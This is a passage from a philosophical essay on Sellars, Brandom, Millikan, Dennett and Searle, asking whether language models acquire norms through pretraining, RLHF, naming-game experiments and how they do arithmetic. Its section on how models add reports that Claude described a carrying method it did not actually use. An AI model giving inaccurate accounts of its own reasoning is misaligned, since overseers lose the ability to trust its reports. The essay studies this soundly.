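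In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, Sachs (2022) explains that, for Sellars, statements about norms are logically irreducible but causally reducible to statements about nature. Logical irreducibility means only that no sentence equating the two kinds of statement is true by its meaning alone, so both kinds may still concern the same events.

Norms are irreducible for a different reason from hurricanes. Someone who knew how all the air and water in a region was moving could work out that there was a hurricane. But however much she knew about how teachers and pupils behave, it would not follow that she ought to carry the one when adding. An intention does not follow from a description alone. For example, "Let's turn off the tap" does not follow from "The bath is overflowing", yet nobody thinks we need something non-physical to get from one to the other.

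The physicist's record therefore included every object and force and lacked only criticism of the woman.

### The Thomist intellect

In "Being and Being Known" (1960), Sellars argues that a similar mistake about the word "means" lies behind the belief in an immaterial intellect. Thomists, the followers of Thomas Aquinas, hold that when someone thinks about triangles, the form of a triangle is present in her intellect. A piece of wood with that form is triangular, but an intellect with it is not. They conclude that the form is present in the intellect in a different way, which they call immaterial.

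Sellars had more respect for this theory than for Descartes's. He agreed that a thought about triangles must differ in itself from a thought about squares, not only in what it is related to. He also agreed that there is an *isomorphism* between the intellect and the world, a match in structure like the one between a map and a town. But he thought Thomists had confused two different ways in which a thought can correspond to things.

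He also rejected the Thomist view that the senses first take in a form and the intellect then abstracts it from them. The blogger shanewagoner97 (2023) explains in *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars* that, for Sellars, something white and a sensation of white do not share a form. We call the sensation "of white" in a derivative sense, because it is the kind of state that white things typically cause. If that is right, the sensation does not contain the form of white for the intellect to abstract. Logical words are another difficulty for the Thomist view, since it is hard to see what anyone could look at to abstract the idea of *not*.

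### A robot that records its surroundings

Sellars separates the two kinds of correspondence by imagining a humanoid robot that sends out high-frequency radiation and uses the reflections to detect the layout of its surroundings. It wanders about, records its "observations" on a tape, and adds "inferences" drawn from them. Its engineers have also wired in some "resolutions", which guide what it does in the circumstances it finds.

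Suppose lightning strikes a tree north of the robot, and thunder follows. The robot puts one kind of mark on its tape for the lightning and another for the thunder, with further marks for the time and place. The arrangement of the marks matches the arrangement of the events. Sellars calls this relation *picturing*. An engineer could describe it completely by saying what causes each mark, how the marks are arranged and how they affect the robot's movements, without saying that the marks mean anything.

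The tape by itself would not picture anything. Sellars compares it with a gramophone record, whose grooves correspond to a piece of music only because of how people make and play records. In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, Sachs connects this with cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback. A machine that has to follow a certain path measures how far its actual movement differs from that path, and uses the difference to correct itself. A robot that expects a clear corridor and bumps into a wall can change its tape in the same way. The psychologist Edward Tolman had already argued in 1948 that rats learn mazes by building and revising something like a map.

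The role of the process also answers the objection that mere matches in structure are easy to find. We could pair the marks on the tape with the pebbles on a beach, just as Putnam paired the states of a rock with those of a computer program. But the pebbles did not cause the marks, and the robot does not use the marks to get around the beach.

If we say instead that a mark *means* lightning, we are classifying it by its function, as when we say that the German word "rot" means red. Sellars calls this *signifying*, and he denies that it is a relation, physical or non-physical, between the mark and lightning. According to Sachs, we can say what the robot's states signify to the extent that we can translate them into our language, which requires us to notice what the robot is responding to and compare its responses with ours.

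On this diagnosis, Thomists saw that a thought about triangles signifies triangles and that something in the thinker really corresponds to triangles, but they took these to be one relation. No ordinary physical relation seemed able to fill both roles, so they concluded that the intellect takes in the nature of the triangle immaterially. Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing* quotes Sellars as writing that "a confusion between signifying and picturing is the root" of this idea.

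Sellars thus accepts only the weakest of the three senses of "immaterial". No physical description can replace the statement that a thought is about triangles, because the statement classifies the thought by its place in a norm-governed practice. But he does not believe in a thinking substance, and he does not think that thinking is a non-physical activity. Near the end of the essay he again allows that thoughts may be states of the brain. (He thought that sensations of colour would be much harder to fit into physics, but that is a different problem from the one about norms.)

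### Can the robot make a mistake?

One day someone welds near the robot, and it records lightning. We naturally call this a mistake, but the engineer's account includes only the fact that a welding torch caused the kind of mark that lightning usually causes. Sellars agrees that picturing does not supply the missing norm. He says pictures can be more or less adequate, but to think of them as correct or incorrect is to think of them as subject to rules of criticism. We are the ones who say that the robot's tape ought to show what happened, and the robot need not be able to say so itself.

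Some philosophers think Sellars separated meaning from the natural world too sharply. O'Callaghan (2014), in *The Identity of Knower and Known*, describes Sellars as putting the match between mind and world in a "Realm of the Real" and confining meaning and truth to a "Realm of the Intentional". If so, a thought about lightning may never connect with the lightning itself. According to Valencia (2025), John McDowell sympathises with much of Sellars's work but challenges the assumptions behind this division. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that we need not equate nature with what natural science describes. He argues that children come to respond to reasons as naturally as they learn to walk, and he calls the resulting abilities "second nature".

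McDowell's view does not bring back the soul, so choosing between him and Sellars matters less here than it may seem. Sellars has the advantage of saying what in the brain could enable us to find our way about. But his account still depends on the shared intentions behind "ought", and intentions are thoughts, so we can't simply use them to explain norms if norms are supposed to explain thoughts.

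### Brandom on how people make norms

Brandom describes norms as a human product. In *Making It Explicit*, he takes up an idea from the seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who said that people impose moral qualities on a world that has none by itself. A strip of land becomes a border when people treat some crossings as permitted and others as forbidden, even though the soil hasn't changed. Brandom says people likewise *institute* the norms for words by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect.

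He first rejects the simpler view that norms are just regularities in what people do. Suppose a man says "Good morning" to his colleagues every morning for a year, except on 4 March, when he says "Good evening". We could say that he regularly says "Good morning" and slipped once. But his behaviour also fits the pattern of saying "Good morning" every day except 4 March, and it fits many other patterns too. If a norm were only a regularity in what he does, we could always find a regularity that made his slip correct.

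Brandom imagines a community in which only people who carry a leaf from a certain tree may enter a certain hut. Nobody has ever stated the rule, but the members use sticks to beat anyone who enters without a leaf, and in doing so they treat the entry as incorrect.

But the beatings can't determine what the norm is either. Like a community's sums, they are finite and may include mistakes, as when someone fails to notice a leaf. Brandom concludes that what matters is whether a person who enters *deserves* a beating. He adds that a punishment may itself be a change of status, such as losing the right to attend a festival. He calls the result "norms all the way down".

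### Is this circular?

An opponent may object that one cannot treat a performance as incorrect without thinking that it is incorrect. If the colleague who crosses out 115 must already think it is wrong, then there were thoughts before there were norms, and Brandom has not explained how thought is possible, a conclusion Chisholm would have welcomed.

Brandom replies that one can treat something in a certain way without having a concept of it. In an example he borrows from Hegel, an animal treats something as food by eating it, without having to judge that it is food. Likewise, people in the hut community can treat an entry as incorrect by reaching for their sticks. They need the words "correct" and "incorrect" only later, to state their rule and argue about it.

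This is a good reply to the charge that thought must come first, but it explains less well what makes a reaction an assessment rather than just a reaction. Cleaner fish provide a useful test. Pairs of cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the larger fish's mucus, and a fish that loses mucus tends to swim away. Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary (2010) imitated this by offering pairs of wrasse two foods on a plate and removing the plate if either wrasse ate the food they preferred. When a female ate the preferred food, the male often chased her, and afterwards she was less likely to do it again. He discouraged her as effectively as the villagers discourage intruders, but that does not settle whether he treated her bite as incorrect.

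If Brandom says yes, norms are much more common than he supposes. If he says no, he has to explain, without using the word "incorrect", what the villagers do that the fish do not. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes the related argument in *Making It Implicit* (2003) that Brandom's theory does no better by his own standards than the reductive theories he rejects.

One difference is that the villagers can criticise a beating afterwards. If the woman shows that she had a leaf all along, someone may throw down his stick, and the others may turn on the man who struck first. The male wrasse never has to justify his chase. This difference separates the two cases fairly well, but "criticise" and "justify" are themselves words about norms, so it does not let us explain norms in simpler terms.

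Brandom does not claim to explain norms in terms of behaviour described without them. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, he says that to see a community as bound by norms is to keep score on its members ourselves, as they do on one another. His reply to the circularity objection therefore succeeds only in part. It explains how norms could exist before anyone had the concept of a norm, but it doesn't reduce norms to something non-normative. Whether this is a serious failure depends on whether Sellars was right about "ought". If calling an act incorrect adds nothing to the contents of the world, a person can use the word without defining it in non-normative terms and still believe that the villagers, their sticks and their leaves are all physical.

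For Brandom, a robot that merely records its surroundings on tape has no commitments of its own, however accurate the recording. When it mistakes a torch for lightning, it breaks one of our norms. That would change if several such robots compared tapes, challenged one another's entries and withdrew the ones they could not defend. Sellars similarly holds that to call something a person is to count it as a member of one's community, whether it is "a featherless biped or a dolphin or a Martian", which suggests that a person need not be human.

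### Millikan on biological functions

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who studied under Sellars, adopted his idea of picturing but thought that biology could also supply the norms. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she explains norms through *proper functions*. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring with hearts, so a heart's function is to pump. A heart is therefore defective if it can't pump, but not if it pumps well without making a noise.

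A function of this kind is more than a regularity in what happens. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. Millikan can therefore accept what Brandom says about regularities and still think that norms are part of nature.

In "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990), Millikan applies the idea to quus. To intercept a passing female, a male hoverfly turns by an angle that depends on how quickly her image moves across his eye. We could invent a second rule that gives the same angles for every image speed hoverflies have ever encountered, and absurd angles for other speeds. Both rules fit everything that male hoverflies have done. She answers that only the first rule explains why turning in this way led to mating, so only the first is the one the fly ought to follow. A fly that turns too far has therefore made an error, even if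 he was disposed to turn that far.

People think about many things that none of their ancestors thought about, such as carburettors. Millikan uses the chameleon to explain how evolution can provide for new cases. The function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If it sits on something of a shade new to chameleons, its skin ought to turn that shade. Similarly, natural selection may have given us ways of learning whose function is to produce states that correspond to whatever we come across.

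Her theory explains the errors of animals better than Brandom's does, but it is less convincing about the errors of speakers. Sachs contrasts a bat that misses a mosquito with a person who calls an alligator a crocodile. Both have made a mistake in a broad sense, but bats have no practices to violate, while other people can correct the speaker and expect her to accept the correction. A biological function may explain why the speaker has a brain that can learn the word "crocodile", but it does not obviously give anyone the right to object when she misuses it.

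Davidson's Swampman (1987) raises a different difficulty. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's matter forms an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. It has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account its heart has no function and its thoughts are not about anything. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but many people find it hard to believe of something that could apparently discuss philosophy. The example does not suggest that anything about Davidson is non-physical, since he and the copy have the same physical structure but different physical histories.

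A robot does have a history. Millikan holds that artefacts get functions from their makers' intentions, so if engineers built the robot to record lightning, a mark triggered by a welding torch is an error. If a factory kept copying some part because of what earlier copies had done, the part could also have a function that nobody intended. That function would not depend on the robot taking part in anyone's conversation.

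### Dennett on prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to attribute thoughts, rather than what they are made of or where they came from. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he considers someone playing chess against a computer. She could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both would probably take too long. Instead she can work out which moves are good for the computer and expect it to make one of them. In this last method, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, she treats the computer as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and as acting rationally on them.

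Dennett's account involves norms here, because she has to know what Black *ought* to do. But she uses them to predict what the computer will do, and does not have to hold it to them.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have beliefs. A lectern does not qualify. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but we could already predict that it would stay where it was. With people, the method is indispensable. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, which is that he could have placed the same order by telephone or letter, or in different words, with the same effect on the market. Only someone who thinks about what the broker wants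 will see this pattern.

Dennett's best example for machines is a vending machine that goes into a state, Q, whenever somebody inserts an American quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it in state Q, the machine has made a mistake. If its owner then moves it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as quarters, the machine works as before. But state Q now ought to mean that somebody has inserted a quarter-balboa, and it is a mistake when an American quarter causes it. Dennett thinks there is no fact about what Q *really* means beyond the job the machine is used for. He says the same about people, except that our job comes from natural selection rather than from an owner.

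Feser would not accept this answer to his question about the broken calculator, because he thinks that human beings, unlike calculators, mean something on their own. Dennett denies that humans differ from calculators in this way.

One may object that the intentional stance needs somebody to take it. If a machine has beliefs because it is useful for an observer to attribute them to it, then the observer needs beliefs of her own, which seem to require another observer. Dennett can reply that the pattern exists even if nobody notices it, just as the broker could have placed his order in other ways even if no Martian had been watching. But this makes the norms look more like a convenience for the observer than something that binds the thing she observes. When a chess computer makes a terrible move, she has a reason to stop predicting that it will play well, but when a friend breaks a promise,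 she has grounds for complaint as well as a reason to change her predictions. Brandom therefore distinguishes things that we merely interpret from things that interpret one another, and he thinks only the latter have thoughts in their own right.

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard assembles an exact copy of Sellars's robot, including the marks on its tape. Dennett would say the copy had the same beliefs as the original, because the same method would predict its movements equally well, while Millikan would say it had no beliefs. Sellars held that a picture must be caused by the things it pictures, so he would say the copy's tape pictured nothing until the robot recorded the next flash of lightning. Brandom would ask whether the copy could defend its entries when challenged, and its origin would matter little to him.

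## Can norm-governed sign use be learned from text and correction?

The engineers who built Sellars's imaginary robot wired in its "inferences". A child learns to make inferences from people who talk to her and correct her, and nobody could list in advance everything she will be able to say. Training a language model looks more like raising the child than wiring the robot. If training and upbringing are similar enough, a machine could acquire concepts the way Sellars thought children do.

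### Brandom on programming and training

In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) asks what one must be able to do to count as saying something, and whether a machine could do it. (The lecture became a chapter of his 2008 book *Between Saying and Doing*.) He takes the important claim of artificial intelligence to be that the ability to talk breaks down into simpler, non-linguistic abilities combined by an algorithm, a fixed set of instructions about what to do and when. For example, a pupil who can multiply, subtract and compare two numbers can do long division by doing these things in the right order.

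Brandom doubts that talking can be broken down into simpler steps the way long division can. When someone learns a new fact, she has to work out which of her other beliefs it affects, and most facts affect very few. Fodor illustrated the difficulty by defining a particle as a *fridgeon* if and only if his refrigerator is on. Switching it on therefore makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon. A sensible person ignores this change, but she can't do so by checking every such property in turn, because there are infinitely many. She also can't ignore every property that sounds contrived, because some of them matter. A doctor, for example, may need to know about the property of having shared a room last week with someone who is now ill.

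Brandom argues that only language users can do this sorting, because only they can pick out such properties. A dog cannot notice fridgeons, so it has not judged them irrelevant by ignoring them. He concludes that we have no reason to expect an algorithm to produce this ability from abilities that creatures without language have.

Brandom shows that sorting the relevant from the irrelevant is not one of the basic abilities, but it doesn't follow that this ability can't be built from them. A pupil who can multiply and subtract but has never heard of division can't pick out quotients either, yet an algorithm that combines those two skills lets her do long division.

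Brandom (2014), in *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality*, uses training to explain how children learn to talk. He describes learning as a loop in which a learner acts, perceives and assesses the result, and acts again. He takes from the American pragmatists the idea that learning resembles evolution, since some habits survive their encounters with the world and others die out. Training differs from an algorithm because it depends on how the learner happens to respond. Wittgenstein, for example, imagined a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Ordinary teaching would fail with him even if the teacher made no mistake.

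The success of neural networks supports half of this. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for conversation, but their programs never came close to what trained networks now do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that nobody programs such models directly, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

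But the contrast between training and algorithms has held up less well. A finished language model is an algorithm that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, which a machine can do without language. So if such a model can talk in Brandom's sense, an algorithm can build talking out of abilities that are not linguistic, even though it took training to find the algorithm. Brandom could reply that the model does not really talk, because it commits itself to nothing. That would save his conclusion, but it would not depend on the argument about fridgeons.

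He could also point out that the people who wrote the networks' training texts already knew what to ignore, and that hardly anyone but a philosopher has written about fridgeons. A model that learns from these texts picks up people's sense of what matters without having to develop its own. But the same is true of a child, who learns from people who can already talk.

### Learning from the next word

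In the first stage of training, a program scores a network on how well it predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. For a text of *T* pieces, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ with *t* running up to *T*, the average error is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next.

Suppose a network is predicting the last word of "The cloth is scarlet, so it is red". For simplicity, suppose it considers only three words, and gives "soft" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.3 and "red" 0.2. Its error on this word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The network computes these probabilities from a score for each word. To reduce the error, the training program raises the score of "red" in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, which is 0.8, and lowers the scores of "soft" and "green" in proportion to their probabilities,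 0.5 and 0.3. If it changes the scores by half of these amounts, "red" rises to about 0.32, "soft" falls to 0.41 and "green" to 0.27, and the error drops to about 1.15. In practice the program changes the values inside the network that produce the scores, so a correction involving "scarlet" can also affect how the network handles "crimson".

This is close to what Sellars described. Like the mother's smiles and corrections, the program's changes strengthen one tendency and weaken another. The network starts with random values and does not need to understand a rule to begin learning. If one of Sellars's terms fits the result, it is "pattern-governed behaviour".

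The example also shows how text could teach inferences. A network can't predict "red" rather than "green" after "scarlet, so it is" unless it relates "scarlet" to the two words differently. Even much simpler programs pick up relations of this kind. *Computation and its Connotations*, an inferentialist's review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, cites Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Networks that start from different random values but learn from the same texts tend to arrive at the same relations between words.

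Sellars thought that words get most of their meaning from what speakers avoid saying. The comparison starts to fail here, because the program lowers the probability of every word that does not come next, whether or not the word would have been a mistake. "Soft" would be a poor conclusion to draw from "scarlet", but both "soft" and "expensive" are correct in "The cloth is scarlet and ..." If the text happens to continue with "soft", the program lowers the probability of "expensive" as if it had been wrong. Over many texts these accidents average out and leave a record of how often people say things, but a word can be rare in a certain place without being incorrect there.

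The fact that people often write something doesn't make it correct either. Suppose that nine texts in ten give 125 as the sum of 68 and 57, and the tenth gives 115, like the tired woman who forgot to carry. Over many such texts, a network that gives 125 a probability of 0.9 and 115 a probability of 0.1 has an average error of about 0.33. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average error of about 0.47. The program therefore pushes the second network to make the mistake more often. Sellars's mother would never do this, because she has the norm in mind. The program uses only the texts, so it treats the woman's mistake like anything else that somebody wrote.

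The texts also contain corrections. "You forgot to carry the one" follows wrong sums much more often than right ones, so a network that has to predict this sentence must be able to tell them apart. A network can also learn that mistakes are less common in a textbook than in a pupil's homework. So the first stage of training can teach a network to recognise mistakes as well as to make them, but it does not teach it to favour correct answers.

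### Learning from judgements

Developers supply that preference in post-training. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential method in 2022. They hired about forty people, who wrote model answers and ranked the answers that a language model produced. The researchers then trained a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number *r*, so that for two answers A and B

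probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If answer A gets a reward of 3 and answer B gets 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. Raters much preferred the new answers, even when they compared a small model trained this way with a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training.

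*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example of the change. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, and the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport. When they put the question to the model as a user would, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person. Pre-training had reinforced guessing, and later training had trained the model not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

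Raters are much more like Sellars's trainers than the people who wrote the texts were. They know the language and follow instructions about what a good answer is when they judge one. In Sellars's terms, the raters follow ought-to-dos, and the model has only to satisfy ought-to-bes. But raters also make mistakes, and the program rewards whatever they approve of. If they tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the model will learn to give confident wrong answers. In subjects such as mathematics, developers can avoid this by having a program check the answers. A model rewarded only for answering 125 to 68 + 57 is being trained towards addition, whatever people have written about that sum.

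Sellars's learner eventually becomes a trainer herself, and may teach by standards that she has changed. A model does not obviously do this. Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers in training, but the developers write the standards and throw out grades they dislike, whereas a mother does not need her own mother's permission to correct her child. Corrections also usually don't last as long in a model. If a user tells a chatbot that it has misused a word, the correction becomes part of the text of that conversation, but the network's parameters don't change, and the next user may meet the same mistake. These differences would not prevent a model from learning the patterns, but they leave open whether learning them is enough to make it a participant in the practice.

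### Conventions among models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of models could settle on a new use for a sign. A model that only repeated its training texts could not do this, since the texts would not contain the new use. The researchers used the *naming game*, in which players try to give the same name to something without agreeing on it beforehand.

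The main experiment used 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step the program picked two at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five games. Its instructions did not mention a group, and no agent earned anything for agreement across the group.

The researchers ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in every case the whole group came to use one letter. Groups using any model but the oldest agreed within about fifteen rounds. A round was roughly enough games for everyone to play. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

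Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even where single agents had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no record of earlier rounds chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. Its preference appeared after it had played. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. Differences like this push a whole group towards M.

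The researchers also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. With one version of Llama, 2 per cent of the group was enough to overturn the weaker convention, while with another it took 67 per cent to overturn the stronger one. In earlier, similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25 per cent.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models' training data might have included descriptions of such games. A model shown the instructions identified a coordination game and predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that all the models they asked interpreted the game as having a single opponent. The best plan in that case is to stick with the first letter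 that works. But if every agent in a group did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

This is a good answer to the charge that the models were acting out a known result, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. In the two-letter game, Llama agents kept a letter 99.4 per cent of the time when it had just worked and changed it 97.3 per cent of the time when it had just failed. A program of a few lines could follow that rule. The researchers also compared their groups with a mathematical model whose agents merely keep lists of words. Those agents reach agreement too, though nobody supposes that they have concepts.

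Later experiments make the agreement look less like a human achievement and more like a result of each model's habits. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models choose between two words after every possible record of play, and used the results to simulate groups of different sizes. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups based on two models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his", although single agents started with nearly the same preferences. In large enough groups, chance no longer affected which word won when a group agreed. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also finds that larger groups suppress accidental drift.

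*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the models which reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple list-keeping agents, which needed a median of 2,076 games. Six stubborn agents in a group of 24 then overturned a convention in 162 games. The models were probably faster because they copy more readily. Most of the Llama agents changed letters after a single failure, whereas a list-keeping agent only adds a new word to its list.

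Agreement isn't certain either. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had groups of 150 agents play the game, using three small models. They say in their summary that the groups always reached consensus, but their results include an exception. Agents using Microsoft's Phi-3, at the setting that makes its answers least random, still hadn't agreed on a word when the run ended after 175,000 steps. They kept adding words to their lists, and for most of the run each had thirty or more.

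In the experiment, a listening agent received its list and a new word, with the question "Do we add [the word] to the list?" If the word was already on the list, the experimenters counted "yes" as correct, because it meant the agents had matched. Phi-3 answered "no" in about a quarter of these cases at the least random setting, and in about 70 per cent at the most random. But "no" is a sensible reply when someone offers to add a word that is already there. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have biased the answers. The agents had no way to raise this objection, so the experimenters alone decided what counted as a mistake.

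The same is true of naming games in general. An agent that plays the wrong letter loses points, but no other agent tells it that this is not what the letter is for, and it cannot answer that the others are wrong. In the original experiment, the instructions asked the model to predict a player's next choice rather than make its own, and the program entered the prediction as the move. The groups still produced a regularity that nobody had planned, and each agent adjusted its use of a sign to the others' use. This is part of what a convention needs, and a parrot could not do it. But the agents cannot criticise a penalty, as Brandom's villagers can criticise a beating.

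### How models add

Addition is a better test because no group of players can vote to change its norm. A person who writes 95 for 36 + 59 may have followed the rule for carrying, remembered the answer, or guessed. To find out which, we usually have to ask her, but with a language model, researchers can also examine the computation that produced the answer.

Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear in response to one kind of thing, such as a number ending in 9. To learn what the features did in sums, they recorded them as the model added each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features led to which others when the model answered 36 + 59.

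The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one, it combined "about 36" with "about 60" and got "about 92". On the other, it combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and got a number ending in 5, apparently from a stored table of such pairs. Together these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without any step that corresponds to carrying a one.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. The model's reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But when they traced the activity behind "95" in this longer exchange, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, by imitating explanations in its training texts.

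The table of endings was more than a collection of memorised sums, because the model also used it to add where the text had no plus sign. The feature for "6 and 9" was active when the model had to complete the date in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, which is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model gave 1998 instead.

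Other models seem to add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that the models add by turning around the helix as if it were a clock. On a clock face with ten marks, from 0 to 9, the last digit of 36 is six tenths of a turn from the top, and the last digit of 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the 5. A clock with a hundred marks would give the last two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) continues this study of the geometry of sums.

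Researchers disagree about how systematically models add. Some had concluded that models combine many rules of thumb and have no coherent method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in a range of models, and argues that the models follow a structured procedure. A model could give correct sums under either account.

In Sellars's terms, Claude conformed to the norm for sums but did not obey the carrying rule it stated, because that rule played no part in producing the answer. Claude may still have been adding, since many people work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and they are adding just as much as someone who carries. Few adults consult a rule to find that 6 and 9 make 15. People also give false accounts of what they did, like the shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings by praising the knit. But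 the finding does mean that we can't take the model's statement of a method as evidence that it used the method.

The difference between conforming and obeying matters most in unusual cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a very small network that Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez had trained to add five-digit numbers. It did well on ordinary sums but failed on some sums like 77778 + 22222. Here the units make 10, and the carried 1 turns each of the next four columns from 9 into 10, giving 100,000. With random digits, a carry runs through all five columns in only about one sum in 22,000, so very few of the training sums included one.

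This network computed something rather like quus, since it departed from addition in cases it had hardly ever encountered. A child who obeys the rule for carrying does not need to have encountered such cases, because she treats the fifth column exactly as she treated the first. If she slips, she can use the same rule to find her mistake.

A larger model can also do this when it writes the sum out column by column. The carried 1 is then part of the text from which the model predicts the next digit. If someone changes that 1 to a 0 and the next digit changes accordingly, the written rule helps determine the answer. The written rule played no part in the short answer that Anthropic's researchers studied.

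## Can there be understanding without perception or feeling?

A language model can learn to add without seeing two heaps of marbles or minding when it gets a sum wrong. John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program could never amount to understanding, however good the results.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He chooses which characters to hand back by following the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes. The slips he receives are questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so a computer does not understand Chinese just by running a program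 either.

Searle concluded that syntax, by which he meant rules for handling signs by their shape, is not enough for semantics, or meaning. *Intensional States and Computer Programs* quotes one of his books, where he says "there is no way you could learn any Chinese" by manipulating the symbols.

Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. This answer relies on what the man would tell us in English. If we asked him in Chinese whether he understood Chinese, he would follow the rules and reply that he did.

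Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, objects that Searle never explains how such a book is possible, and suggests that it belongs in a fairy tale. Language models have made it easier to believe in, because a person could in principle do a model's multiplications and additions on paper. If the model had 100 billion adjustable values, each word or part of a word would take about 200 billion steps. Someone doing one step a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years for each one. When we judge that nobody in the room understands Chinese, we picture a clerk with a thick manual. It is not clear that we can trust this judgement about something so different.

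### Is meaning something added to signs?

Peregrin (2011) writes in *The Past of Meaning* that for centuries most philosophers thought of a word's meaning as a piece of "mind-stuff" glued to the word. On this view, the slips in Searle's room are words with no mind-stuff attached. Peregrin contrasts this view with a newer approach that starts from what people do with words. Someone who takes the newer approach can agree with Searle that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but will give a different reason.

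A woman in Beijing could read the same slips as the man in Searle's Chinese room. Like him, she receives and produces shapes, and no single neuron in her brain understands Chinese. But she can also order soup, complain when the waiter brings tea, and tell a friend what "soup" means. The man can do none of this, because he can't connect the characters with anything else he does. He lacks most of the practice the characters belong to, and we can say this without supposing that the woman adds a meaning to each one.

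Searle's slogan also conflates two kinds of rule. Some rules of syntax determine only which strings of signs are sentences, and a program that followed only these could produce grammatical nonsense. Other rules, which logicians also call syntactic, determine what one may infer from what. A system that used "if" correctly in every inference would not seem to lack anything needed to understand the word. "Soup" is different, because a person who understands it can usually recognise soup. So Searle is right that steps from sign to sign are not enough for understanding "soup", but it doesn't follow that they are never enough for understanding a word.

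Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Searle and his critics, for example, could agree about every slip of paper that goes into or out of the Chinese room and still disagree about whether there is any understanding.

### Borrowed meaning

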